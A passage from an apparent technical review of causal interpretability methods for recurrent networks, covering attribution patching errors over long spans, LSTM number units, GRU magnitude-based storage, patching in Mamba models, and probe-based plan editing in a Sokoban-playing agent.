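In a green run the sum is 2 and $m$ is almost exactly 1. Setting either group to zero lowers the sum to 1 but $m$ only to 0.995, while setting both to zero lowers $m$ to 0. Mueller calls this overdetermination and compares it to two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same time. In a related case, preemption, a backup takes over only when the main component fails, so ablation finds the main component and misses the backup.

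Patching can succeed where ablation fails. Setting A to the red value, −1, instead of zero brings the sum to 0 and removes the preference for left. But this depends on how the network combines the copies. If the agent turns left whenever either group holds green, patching both groups at step 10 and resetting one at step 20 still leaves it turning left. The right turn returns only when both are reset. Denoising still works in this case. Mueller, like Heimersheim and Nanda, recommends injecting content as well as removing it.

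Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found backups in large language models but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in them. Searching for it takes a lot of compute, because the agent's 300 numbers at 38 steps give 11,400 places to patch and about 65 million pairs of places. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, although such a search has little information to guide it when each component's separate effect is close to zero.

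### Attribution patching over long spans

Even 11,400 separate runs are a lot for a large network. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the single-site effects at once. For number $i$ of the state at step $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{t,i} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_{t,i}}\,\big(h^{\text{source}}_{t,i} - h^{\text{base}}_{t,i}\big).$$

The first factor is the rate at which the behaviour $m$ responds to small changes at that site, and the second is the change that a patch would make there. The researcher needs one base run, one source run and one backward pass, which is the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients. The result is a first-order estimate of the effect of patching, and the researcher can then check the highest-scoring sites with exact patching.

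The estimate's accuracy varies greatly even in ordinary transformers. In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation with exact patching ($R^2$ = 0.27). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of model and task and found that the average error on the five components with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. For the robot-control model π0.5, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (r = 0.089), and for one type of altered instruction the estimate had the wrong sign.

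Zhang and Wang trace the error to curvature. If $\delta$ is the change that the patch makes and $H$ the table of second derivatives of $m$, then

$$\text{exact effect} - \text{estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}.$$

Earlier work focused on curvature close to the patched component. *AtP* (2024) showed that the estimate misses important components when attention is saturated, and fixed this by computing the change in attention exactly and approximating only the downstream effect. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Their correction computes the quadratic term with one extra backward pass. It reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6% on one task, but overshot on another where the patch made a very large change, raising the error from 22% to 47%.

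They studied single-token changes in ordinary transformers. In a recurrent network, the downstream part grows with the span, since $f$ is applied thirty more times after a patch at step 10 but only once after a patch at step 39. The switch from the previous section, $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$, gives an extreme case when the base run rests at +0.957, the source run rests at −0.957, and the patch replaces the whole state.

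| Steps from patch to measurement | Exact effect | Attribution patching | With the second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.915 | −0.32 | −1.49 |
| 2 | −1.915 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −1.915 | −0.0002 | −0.001 |
| 20 | −1.915 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The exact effects form the familiar plateau. The estimates rise steeply towards the end, which makes it look as if the stored value matters only in the last step or two. The correction helps over one step but fails over longer distances, because the curvature at the rest point also shrinks with distance.

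For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several smaller moves and correct each one. This also fails over 20 steps of the switch. The final state jumps from one rest point to the other as the starting value crosses zero, where the slope is $2^{20}$, or about a million. With five moves, all the sample points miss the jump and the estimate is nearly zero. With ten, one point falls exactly on zero and the estimate is about −200,000.

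Few real networks are as abrupt as this, and some are much easier to analyse. If a network carries a number forward almost unchanged, its slope is close to 1 at every step and attribution patching gives the right answer over any span. But a researcher can't tell from the estimates alone which case applies, because a low score at an early step may mean either that the site doesn't matter or that the gradient has shrunk to almost nothing on the way back.

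*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this in trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which have gates that control how much of the state to keep at each step. The networks classified series of 100 steps in which only a known block of entries was informative and the rest was noise. When the block was between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, so it must have used the block, yet the overlap between the block and the inputs with high gradients was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the block was in the last 30 steps, accuracy was 100% and the overlap was only 0.019. The overlap was also zero when the block was in the first 30 steps, but the LSTM had barely learned the task in that case (53.4% accuracy), so this result is not evidence against gradients.

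Ismail and colleagues addressed this with a new architecture in which each step can attend to all earlier inputs, giving the gradient a short path back to them. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) kept the LSTM but changed its training, which removed the bias towards late steps on similar data. Both methods produce a different network, so neither helps explain an existing one.

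For existing networks, it is more useful to check the estimates against a few exact patches. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2 and that the errors were consistent enough to predict from a small calibration set. For the corridor agent, exact patches at steps 5, 10, 20 and 30 would show whether the estimates shrink with distance while the true effects don't.

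### Earlier methods for recurrent networks

Before patching became common, researchers tried to divide a recurrent network's output among its earlier inputs. An LSTM invites this because its long-term store, the cell state $c_t$, changes by a simple rule:

$$c_t = q_t\, c_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (q_{t+1}\, q_{t+2} \cdots q_T)\, u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the content written at step $t$, $q_t$ is the share of the old content that the "forget gate" keeps, and $c_0$ is zero. If the lamp writes 1 at step 3 and the gate keeps 99% at each of the next 37 steps, 0.69 is left at the fork. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) scores inputs in this way, by multiplying the evidence added at a step by the share that survives later forgetting.

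The sum is exact, but it doesn't measure causal effect, because the gates depend on earlier inputs. Suppose a green lamp at step 3 writes nothing and only causes a gate to open at step 4, which lets in a constant. The decomposition then attributes the contribution to step 4, although changing the lamp at step 3 would change the turn.

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced in *Beyond Word Importance* (2018), deals with gates more carefully. It splits the LSTM's state at each step into a part due to a chosen phrase and a part that involves everything else, then carries both through the gates to divide the final score between them. When a gate that depends on one part multiplies content from the other, the user of the method has to choose which part gets the product. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) made that choice explicit by listing the interactions that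 count as the phrase's own. This makes the method more transparent, but the resulting scores still depend on which interactions are listed.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs of each operation so that the total stays the same. In the LSTM version, when a gate multiplies a signal, the signal receives all of the share and the gate receives none. A lamp that acts only by opening a gate would again get no credit. Ismail and colleagues cite a proof that one common form of the method is equivalent to a modified gradient, and they treat simple gradients as representative of the whole family. RelP (2025) returns to the idea of relevance propagation, and Zhang and Wang list it among the attribution rules that have improved the search for circuits.

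RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) is instead a method for training agents whose reward arrives long after the action that earned it. An LSTM predicts the episode's total reward at each step, and the change in that prediction becomes the step's reward. In the corridor, an agent that turns correctly gets the same reward for either colour, so the prediction needn't change when the lamp lights. It changes at step 40, when the agent turns correctly or incorrectly. RUDDER would rightly credit the turn, but this doesn't show where the agent stored the colour.

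Exact interventions have largely become the standard of proof. Zhang and Wang report that researchers studying large models usually search broadly with low-compute approximations, then directly patch a short list of candidates.

### Step-decomposed influence in looped transformers

A more recent method assigns credit to training examples separately for each recurrent step. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, start from TracIn, an existing estimate of how much training on example $z$ helped a model on example $z'$:

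$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla \ell(w_k; z) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_k; z').$$

Here $w_k$ is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training, $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at that point, and $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss, the direction in weight space that increases the loss fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that reduced the loss on $z$ also reduced it on $z'$, so the influence is positive.

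A looped model uses the same weights in every loop, so the gradient on $z'$ is a sum with one term for each loop, $\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \cdots + \phi_\tau$. Step-decomposed influence keeps these terms apart:

$$I_t(z, z') = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla \ell(w_k; z) \cdot \phi_t(w_k; z').$$

The scores for all the loops add up exactly to the TracIn score for the looped weights, but separate scores can reveal effects that the total hides. For example, if the training gradient is (1, 2) and two loops contribute (3, 0) and (1, −2) to the test gradient, their influences are +3 and −3, and the TracIn score is zero. The researchers can also split the training gradient by loop instead, or split both gradients to get a table with a score for each pair of training and test loops. Storing full gradients for every loop would take too much memory, so they compress the gradients during the backward pass. On a 135-million-parameter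 model, the compressed scores had a relative error of about 4%.

The score for loop 5 measures how much training on $z$ helped or hurt through the use of the weights in that loop. It doesn't measure what the state contained afterwards. For the corridor agent, the method could identify training walks that shaped the update at step 20, but it would not locate the units that held the colour.

Kaissis and colleagues first applied it to parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained a small looped transformer on strings of up to 21 bits, and it was 100% accurate on strings of 40 bits. On the string 0101…, the influence rose and fell with a period of four loops. The model's confidence in its answer had the same period and rose sharply one loop after the influence peaked. The hidden states also nearly repeated every four loops and fell into four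 clusters that the network visited in order.

The running parity of 0101… goes 0, 1, 1, 0 and then repeats, so a period of four is expected. The researchers then replaced the model's readout with a table that assigned an answer to each cluster. The table was always right on held-out alternating strings and about 93% accurate on the general test set of 40-bit strings. This shows that the cluster predicts the answer very well, but the researchers didn't test whether the network uses these states. That would require moving the state from one cluster to another and checking whether the later loops continued from there.

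For Sudoku, the researchers measured difficulty by the number of blank cells. Harder puzzles benefited more from additional loops, up to a limit of about 64 loops according to the paper's text, or about 32 according to a chart caption. The total size of the influence scores also declined more slowly over the loops on harder puzzles. Hard training puzzles had about twice as much influence on themselves as easy ones did (a median of 0.451 against 0.225), which the researchers interpreted as a sign of memorisation. They also had more influence on test puzzles, and slightly more of that influence came from later loops. On hard test puzzles, loops 17 to 32 accounted for 25.3% of the influence of hard training puzzles, compared with 24.3% for easy ones. This difference is statistically significant but too small to support the idea that easy examples shape the early loops and hard ones the late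 loops.

The third model was a 328-million-parameter chat model, tested on school mathematics problems with 2 to 16 loops. Influence grew almost exponentially towards the end of each run, and the last loop usually contributed at least half of it, however many loops the model ran. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the state contains a loop counter, so that the model can represent which loops are the last four. This is hard to reconcile with how the model runs, because unless the network receives the total number of loops in advance, its state after loop 4 is the same whether the run stops there or continues to loop 16.

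Fading gradients are a simpler explanation. If each loop halves the effect of a small change in the state, the last loop receives about half of the total influence, the one before it a quarter, and so on, however long the run is. Step-decomposed influence uses the same backward pass as attribution patching, so a low score for an early loop is open to the same doubt. Kaissis and colleagues also caution that gradient alignment does not show that removing a training example would change the model's behaviour.

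## Experiments on networks that read sequences: LSTMs, GRUs and state-space models

Step-specific interventions on recurrent language models date from 2018, when most such models were LSTMs that read a sentence word by word and predicted the next word. Like the corridor, the standard test required the network to retain early information for later use. In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb is singular because "boy" is, but the network reads "boy" several steps before it has to predict the verb. In between, it reads "cars", which linguists call an attractor because it points to the wrong verb form.

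### Correcting the state at the subject

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. Giulianelli and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Each layer of an LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a memory cell and a hidden vector computed from it, so this network's full hidden state has four vectors.

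They first used probes to find out where the errors began. They trained a separate probe for grammatical number at each step from subject to verb, then tested each probe on all the other steps. The probe trained at the subject did poorly at other steps, while those trained between the subject and the verb worked on each other's data. The network therefore seems to encode number in one form at the subject and in another, more stable form afterwards. In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the next word, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance.

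This made the subject the natural place to intervene. The researchers stopped the LSTM there, applied a probe to each of the four vectors, and measured the error $E$ between the probe's prediction and the correct number. They then moved each vector $v$ slightly in the direction that reduced the error,

$$v \leftarrow v - 0.5\,\nabla_v E,$$

and let the network read the rest of the sentence without further help. This is one-step steering in which the probe supplies both the direction and the size of the push.

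Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the originals. The test set had 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the gains were 3 and 18 extra correct answers. In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the LSTM had slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests" (log-scores of −5.70 and −5.75). After the correction it preferred "suggests" (−6.44 and −5.69), and the scores of the words between "estimate" and the verb had barely changed.

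The correction lasted until the verb, six steps later, even with an attractor at the third step. Probes stayed more accurate than in uncorrected runs, and for some components this advantage grew. The advantage also appeared in the LSTM's gates, which the researchers hadn't edited. Over these six steps, the network therefore carried the new content forward instead of restoring the old.

The researchers needed to know the right answer to make the correction, so the method tests whether the probes had found usable content and isn't a way to repair the model. The improvement in verb choice suggests that they had. Giulianelli and colleagues don't report a comparison with random pushes of the same size, or with pushes towards the wrong grammatical number in sentences the LSTM got right, either of which would make the evidence stronger. The experiment also doesn't show which units carried the correction,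 because they edited whole vectors.

### Two units that carry number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, answered part of that question in the same LSTM. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured its accuracy on several types of sentence. When an attractor stood between subject and verb, only zeroing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently brought accuracy close to chance.

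| Sentence type | Intact accuracy | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car greet…" | 92.0% | 48.0% | loss under 10% |
| "The boy near the cars greets…" | 87.2% | loss under 10% | 54.2% |
| "The boys near the car kindly greet…" | 99.2% | 63.7% | loss under 10% |
| "The boy near the cars kindly greets…" | 91.2% | loss under 10% | 54.0% |
| Wikipedia sentences, mixed | 93.9% | 75.3% | loss under 10% |

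Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Recordings of the gates suggest why. When the LSTM reads a singular subject, unit 988 opens its input gate and stores a strongly negative value. The input gate then closes, and the forget gate preserves the value until the verb. After a plural subject the unit probably stores very little, so setting it to zero makes little difference. The singular unit's effect would not have shown up in the mixed Wikipedia sentences, and finding it required sentences built for the purpose.

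Neither ablation hurt performance on easy sentences such as "The boy probably greets the guy", because other units also encode grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such units, which track the number of the most recent noun and switch when an attractor appears. Ablating all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of ten units. The main results also held in LSTMs trained from other random starting points.

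These findings complicate the 2018 explanation by Giulianelli and colleagues, who traced the errors to the LSTM storing the number poorly when it read the subject. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the two long-range units nearly always held the right number even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb, and they suggest that the short-range units interfered. A correction to whole vectors could have worked through either group. Applying it to the two long-range units alone, and then to all the other units, would show which explanation is right.

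The ablations also lasted the whole sentence, so they show that a unit is needed at some point before the verb, but not when. Lakretz and colleagues inferred the timing from recorded activity and the network's weights. Another unit, 1150, is active from the subject to the verb, and its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards keeping their content and the input gates towards blocking new content. A one-step ablation could test this account directly. If unit 1150 were zeroed only as the LSTM read "cars", the number units should take in the wrong number.

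### Steering an LSTM at every step

The first steering vectors were sustained interventions too. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, looks back on experiments from 2019 that tested whether a single vector could make an LSTM with fixed weights produce a chosen sentence word for word. The vector $z$ was added to the previous hidden and cell states at every step,

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1} + z,\; x_t),$$

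and an optimiser adjusted $z$ until the sentence became as probable as possible. In the largest of three LSTMs, with 1,024 units per layer, the vectors recovered at least 99% of the words and word-pieces.

$z$ was added at every time step because its information would fade if it were added only once. As with any sustained intervention, the result doesn't show what the network could have retained by itself. The vectors could even make the LSTM output random sequences of up to 28 word-pieces almost perfectly, so producing a sentence this way is weak evidence about how the LSTM stores its own sentences. But ordinary sentences were easier to recover than random sequences of similar length, so the method did use what the network had learned about language.

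In 2022, Subramani and colleagues repeated the idea on GPT-2 and found that adding the vector at one step worked almost as well as adding it at every step. Adding it only at the first position, in a single middle layer, gave a score of 99.25 or 99.80 out of 100 for overlap with the target text, depending on where in the layer they added it. Adding it at all positions gave 100. One step might not be enough in an LSTM, where later steps can't attend directly to the altered one. The paper also introduced steering by the difference between two averages, originally averages of these optimised vectors.

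### GRUs that store a sequence by magnitude

The 2018 correction, steering and most patches of part of a state all assume that content is a direction in the state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small networks in which this assumption fails. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which resemble LSTMs but carry only one vector, to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. After the last symbol, that vector contains all the network's information about the sequence.

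The small GRUs appear to store position by size. Suppose each symbol has its own direction, $e_a$, $e_b$ and so on, and the network stores the sequence "b, d, a" as

$$h = 1\,e_b + 0.1\,e_d + 0.01\,e_a.$$

The readout picks the strongest component and outputs "b". The network then receives "b" as its next input and removes that component, leaving "d" as the strongest. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. The GRU gradually closes its gates as it reads, so each new symbol's component is smaller than the last.

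A linear patch can't replace just the second symbol in such a state, because the direction $e_d$ represents "d" in every position. Copying the component along $e_d$ from another run therefore copies that run's contributions from all positions. To change the second symbol from "d" to "c", an experimenter has to add $0.1\,(e_c - e_d)$, where 0.1 is the factor for the second position.

Csordás and colleagues tried both approaches on the GRU's state after the network had read the sequence and before it began repeating it. For the linear patch, they trained a rotation of the state and an assignment of the rotated dimensions to sequence positions. They then copied the dimensions for chosen positions from a source run into a base run. They also tried assigning dimensions to pairs of neighbouring symbols. For the magnitude-aware edit, they learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position.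 They counted an intervention as successful if the GRU then produced the sequence with exactly the intended symbols changed.

| Numbers in the state | Repeats correctly without intervention | Linear patch, single symbols | Linear patch, pairs | Magnitude-aware edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
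| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Although the linear patches failed on the 64-number GRU, the network must keep the symbols in its state and use them, since it repeats 97% of sequences and has nothing else to repeat them from. A failed linear patch is evidence only against the particular arrangement that the patch assumed, and doesn't show that the storage is nonlinear. In the 256-number GRU, patches for single symbols worked 18% of the time and patches for pairs worked 97% of the time, so the content did lie in linear subspaces, but the first attempt had looked for the wrong variable. The search can also fail, so the researchers tested it on equally small GRUs trained to produce the sequence without receiving their own output back, and there it found linear subspaces.

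A successful intervention is similarly ambiguous. The magnitude-aware edit worked 94% of the time on the largest GRU, even though linear patches had shown that this network uses a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit's learned scales can imitate the network's gates, which also close in sequence. The edit's success therefore supports magnitude-based storage in the small networks only in combination with the failure of linear patches there. When a control prevented the scale from changing exponentially with position, the edit's success rate fell to 21%.

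Like the patches, a linear probe and a small nonlinear network both failed when trained to read all the symbols at once from the 64-number state. Probes that removed one symbol before reading the next succeeded. It isn't known whether larger networks on realistic tasks store anything this way. Csordás and colleagues note that this storage scheme suits sequences that a network reads back in order, but that it can't serve as a general memory.

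### Two places to patch in Mamba

State-space models brought recurrence back to larger language models. Mamba, the best known, is a stack of layers, and each layer carries its own recurrent state along the text. For layer $l$ at token $i$, the update has the form

$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i \circ h_{i-1}^{(l)} + b_i,$$

where $a_i$ sets how much of each stored number to keep, $b_i$ is the new content, and $\circ$ means multiplying number by number. Both depend on the current token and the few before it, which the layer first blends in a short convolution. The layer then adds its output to a running vector for that token, and the next layer takes this vector as its input.

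A researcher can patch the running vector at one token or the recurrent state that links tokens. These interventions test different things, even though both can be described as patches "at layer 20, token 5". Patching the running vector after layer 20 changes what layers 21 and above receive at that token, and so what they write into their own states, but leaves the states of layers 1 to 20 unchanged. Patching the recurrent state of layer 20 changes what that layer passes to all later tokens.

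Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, mainly used the first kind, on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. For the prompt "Pelé professionally played", they copied in running vectors from "Michael Jordan professionally played" and measured how far the answer moved from soccer to basketball. Across 400 facts, the patch worked at the last token of the subject in early to middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. At that last token, it had a negligible effect up to layer 46, after which the patching score jumped to 1.

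The late effect is unsurprising, because a late vector at the final token already contains most of the answer. The early effect is more informative, because a vector restored at "Jordan" can influence the answer only if higher layers carry its content along the text to the final token. Transformers show the same two sites, so at this level of detail a method developed on transformers also worked on a recurrent model.

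Finding the link between the two sites was harder. In a transformer, researchers can cut the attention from one token to another without changing anything else. In Mamba, the state merges the contributions of all earlier tokens, and the convolution and the nonlinear function after it make it difficult to remove one token's contribution to a single later token. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's input to the convolution and the recurrent state with an average, in ten neighbouring layers at a time, which blocked its contribution to every later token. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the right answer most in the early layers and again around layers 43 to 48. They acknowledge that blocking the subject also alters the tokens in between, so the result doesn't show that the final token draws on the subject directly.

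Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, patched the recurrent state in a 130-million-parameter Mamba with 24 layers. They studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in the text predicts "B" when "A" appears again. Just before the second "A", they replaced one layer's state with its value from a run in which another token had followed the first "A". They blocked the change from spreading through any other layer's recurrent state. Patching layer 17 had the largest effect, patching layer 20 had a weaker one, and patching the other layers had almost none.

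Wang and colleagues then found that the content of layer 17's state had entered one token after "B", because the convolution combined "A" and "B" and delivered the result a step late. They don't know why the network does this, though they saw a similar delay in an early look at another task. A researcher who patched the layer's state right after the network read "B" would therefore find little effect and could wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't store the pair.

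### Overlapping sets of heads in Mamba-2

Lakretz and colleagues found two units by ablating each unit in the network. In larger models, researchers often choose candidates with a probe and ablate only those. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether this method picks out a unique set in Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba that groups its channels into heads. All the channels in a head share one gate, which controls how strongly each token writes into the state. Some of these gates respond strongly to boundary tokens such as line breaks and the marker that opens a text.

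The researchers chose heads in two ways. Set A contained heads whose gates responded to the opening marker but to no other class of boundary token, and set B contained the heads with the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. The researchers suppressed each set's output and compared the rise in prediction error with the rise from suppressing random heads. They measured error in nats, where one extra nat means that the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

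| Model and tokens scored | Set A | Set B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Set B did at least as much damage as set A in every row, and about four times as much at 1.3 billion parameters, so a researcher who had found only set A would have missed heads that matter more. However, the last two columns weaken the idea that two separate groups each do the job. Without the shared heads, both sets did more damage than random heads only for line breaks in the larger model. In the other three rows, one of the two sets did no more damage than random heads, or less (the negative values). The sets overlap very little, but the few heads they share account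 for much of the effect.

Jiang and Zhang also found that the gate signal used to choose the heads explains little of their importance. Removing the token-dependent part of that signal in set A's heads changed the error by at most 0.16 nats, whereas suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The gate signal identified important heads, but the model hardly used the gates' response to particular tokens. The heads also mattered for more than boundary tokens. When the larger model had to retrieve a fact from a 1,024-token text, suppressing them reduced its successes from 30 out of 30 to none, while suppressing equally active heads outside the set left retrieval intact.

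### Scaling activations in state-space models

Steering has also broadened since the LSTM experiments. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiply activations by a constant instead of adding a vector. They look for a layer where information seems to pass through a narrow set of parameters (layer 20 in a small Mamba), choose what they call activation subspaces there, and multiply them by 5 or 2, depending on how much removing them lowers performance. With settings tuned on general text, this improved results by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

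The gain may be useful in practice, but it does little to locate the bottleneck. The procedure selected 668 of Mamba's 768 subspaces, and any other selection of that size would share at least 568 of them, so it would be hard to show that these particular subspaces form the bottleneck. The method doesn't identify a time step either, because Mohan and colleagues define each subspace through a weighted sum of states over the whole text. The analysis therefore does not separate when content enters the state from when the model uses it.

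### New input at every step, over short spans

In all of these experiments, the network keeps receiving input after the intervention. This makes some results more convincing, since the corrected number in the 2018 LSTM survived an attractor that favored the other number. But the state doesn't determine the outcome alone, because incoming words help set an LSTM's gates and the small GRUs need their own previous output as input to reach the next symbol. These experiments don't show how a change would develop in a network that repeats its computation with no new words.

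Most of the spans are also short. The LSTM correction had to last six steps, the GRUs stored at most nine symbols, and the prompts about facts were a few words long. The retrieval test in Mamba-2 covered 1,024 tokens, but it varied only which heads were suppressed, not when they were suppressed. Six steps are too few to distinguish stable storage from slow decay, because a network that loses 10% of a change at each step still has about half of it left after six.

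## Experiments on recurrent game-playing agents

The most detailed interventions on recurrent game-playing agents use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Good play requires looking many moves ahead, and researchers have tried to find out whether an agent stores a plan in its hidden state and acts on it.

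### Sokoban and an agent with two clocks

The agent in these studies uses the DRC(3,3) architecture (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It stacks three convolutional LSTM layers and runs the stack three times before each move. A convolutional LSTM keeps a small state for each square of the board. It updates each square's state from that state and the states of neighbouring squares, using the same weights for every square. The third layer's output feeds into the first layer on the next run.

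The agent therefore operates on two time scales, moves and ticks. It runs the stack three times per move, and each run is a tick. The observation changes only after the agent moves. Every layer also receives the encoded board at every tick, so the network has input injection within each move. To describe an intervention fully, a researcher has to specify the move, tick, layer and square.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a recurrent agent on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for good outcomes but gives it no simulator for looking ahead. The agent's hidden state has 192 numbers for each square, or 19,200 for the 10×10 board. It solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones.

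### Rewriting the plan at one square

The researchers trained linear probes to read the agent's future moves from its state. For each square, the box-direction probe predicts which way the agent will next push a box off that square, or that it never will. The agent-direction probe predicts which way the agent will next leave the square. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 100. The box-direction probe scored 86.4 and could predict pushes 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy.

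To test whether the agent uses this content, they edited the state so that the probe would read a different direction. If $p$ is the probe's weight vector for the desired direction and $h$ the state, the edited state is

$$h' = h + \frac{p\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}.$$

The edit is the smallest change to the state $h$ that raises the probe's score, $h \cdot p$, to a chosen level $\alpha$. For example, let $h = (1, 0)$, $p = (3, 4)$ and $\alpha = 13$. The score starts at 3, so it has to rise by 10. The squared length of $p$ is 25, so the edit adds 10/25 of $p$, giving $h' = (2.2, 1.6)$ and a score of 13. If the score is already above $\alpha$, the edit changes nothing. Ordinary steering would add the same vector however strongly the state already pointed that way. The researchers also set the scores for the competing directions to zero.

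| Probe | Accuracy (F1) | Edit redirects the agent, average | Edit redirects the agent, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent-direction and next-box probes decode their targets fairly well, but editing along them rarely changes what the agent does. Only the box-direction probe identifies content that is clearly usable.

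The best-case column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the agent seemed to resist edits that would trap a box, such as pushing it against a wall that it would later have to move away from. The agent may resist such edits, but the higher best-case figures don't establish that it does. Three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time, so having three tries could by itself explain the rise to 82.5%.

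### What happens when the editing stops

The researchers could lock the agent into one of two equally good plans. But when they forced a worse plan and then stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. They suggest this happened because they had edited only the square where the box, target or agent currently was. The other squares still held the old plan, which made the state inconsistent.

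This would be restoration from untouched copies, but two other explanations also fit. The network receives the board again at every tick, so the agent could recompute the old plan even if the edit had erased it completely. The agent may also have compared the two plans and dropped the worse one, which would be good planning rather than a failed edit. Editing every square along both routes would help distinguish these explanations, and a later experiment on the same network nearly did this.

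### Steering the agent through whole levels

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained DRC(3,3) agent and tested longer stretches of behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. The routes are for the agent in "Agent-Shortcut" levels and for a box in "Box-Shortcut" levels. For each type, they made 25 designs and rotated and reflected them to get 200 levels.

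The researchers edited the agent's state by adding a probe's vector at chosen squares. On the short route they added the vector for "never", meaning that the agent would never step onto that square or push a box off it. At the start of the long route they added the vector for the first step along that route. They renewed the "never" edits at every move, and the edit at the start of the long route until the agent had used that square. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length.

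| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (±32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (±36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (±37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The trained probes did far better on average, but the random probes sometimes varied widely, as shown by the standard deviations over five probes in brackets. An average of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 is possible only if at least one of the five random probes succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. At least one arbitrary vector therefore diverted the agent quite reliably, perhaps by disrupting the short route without writing anything meaningful there. The box result at layer 3 is the most convincing, because the random probes almost never worked in that case.

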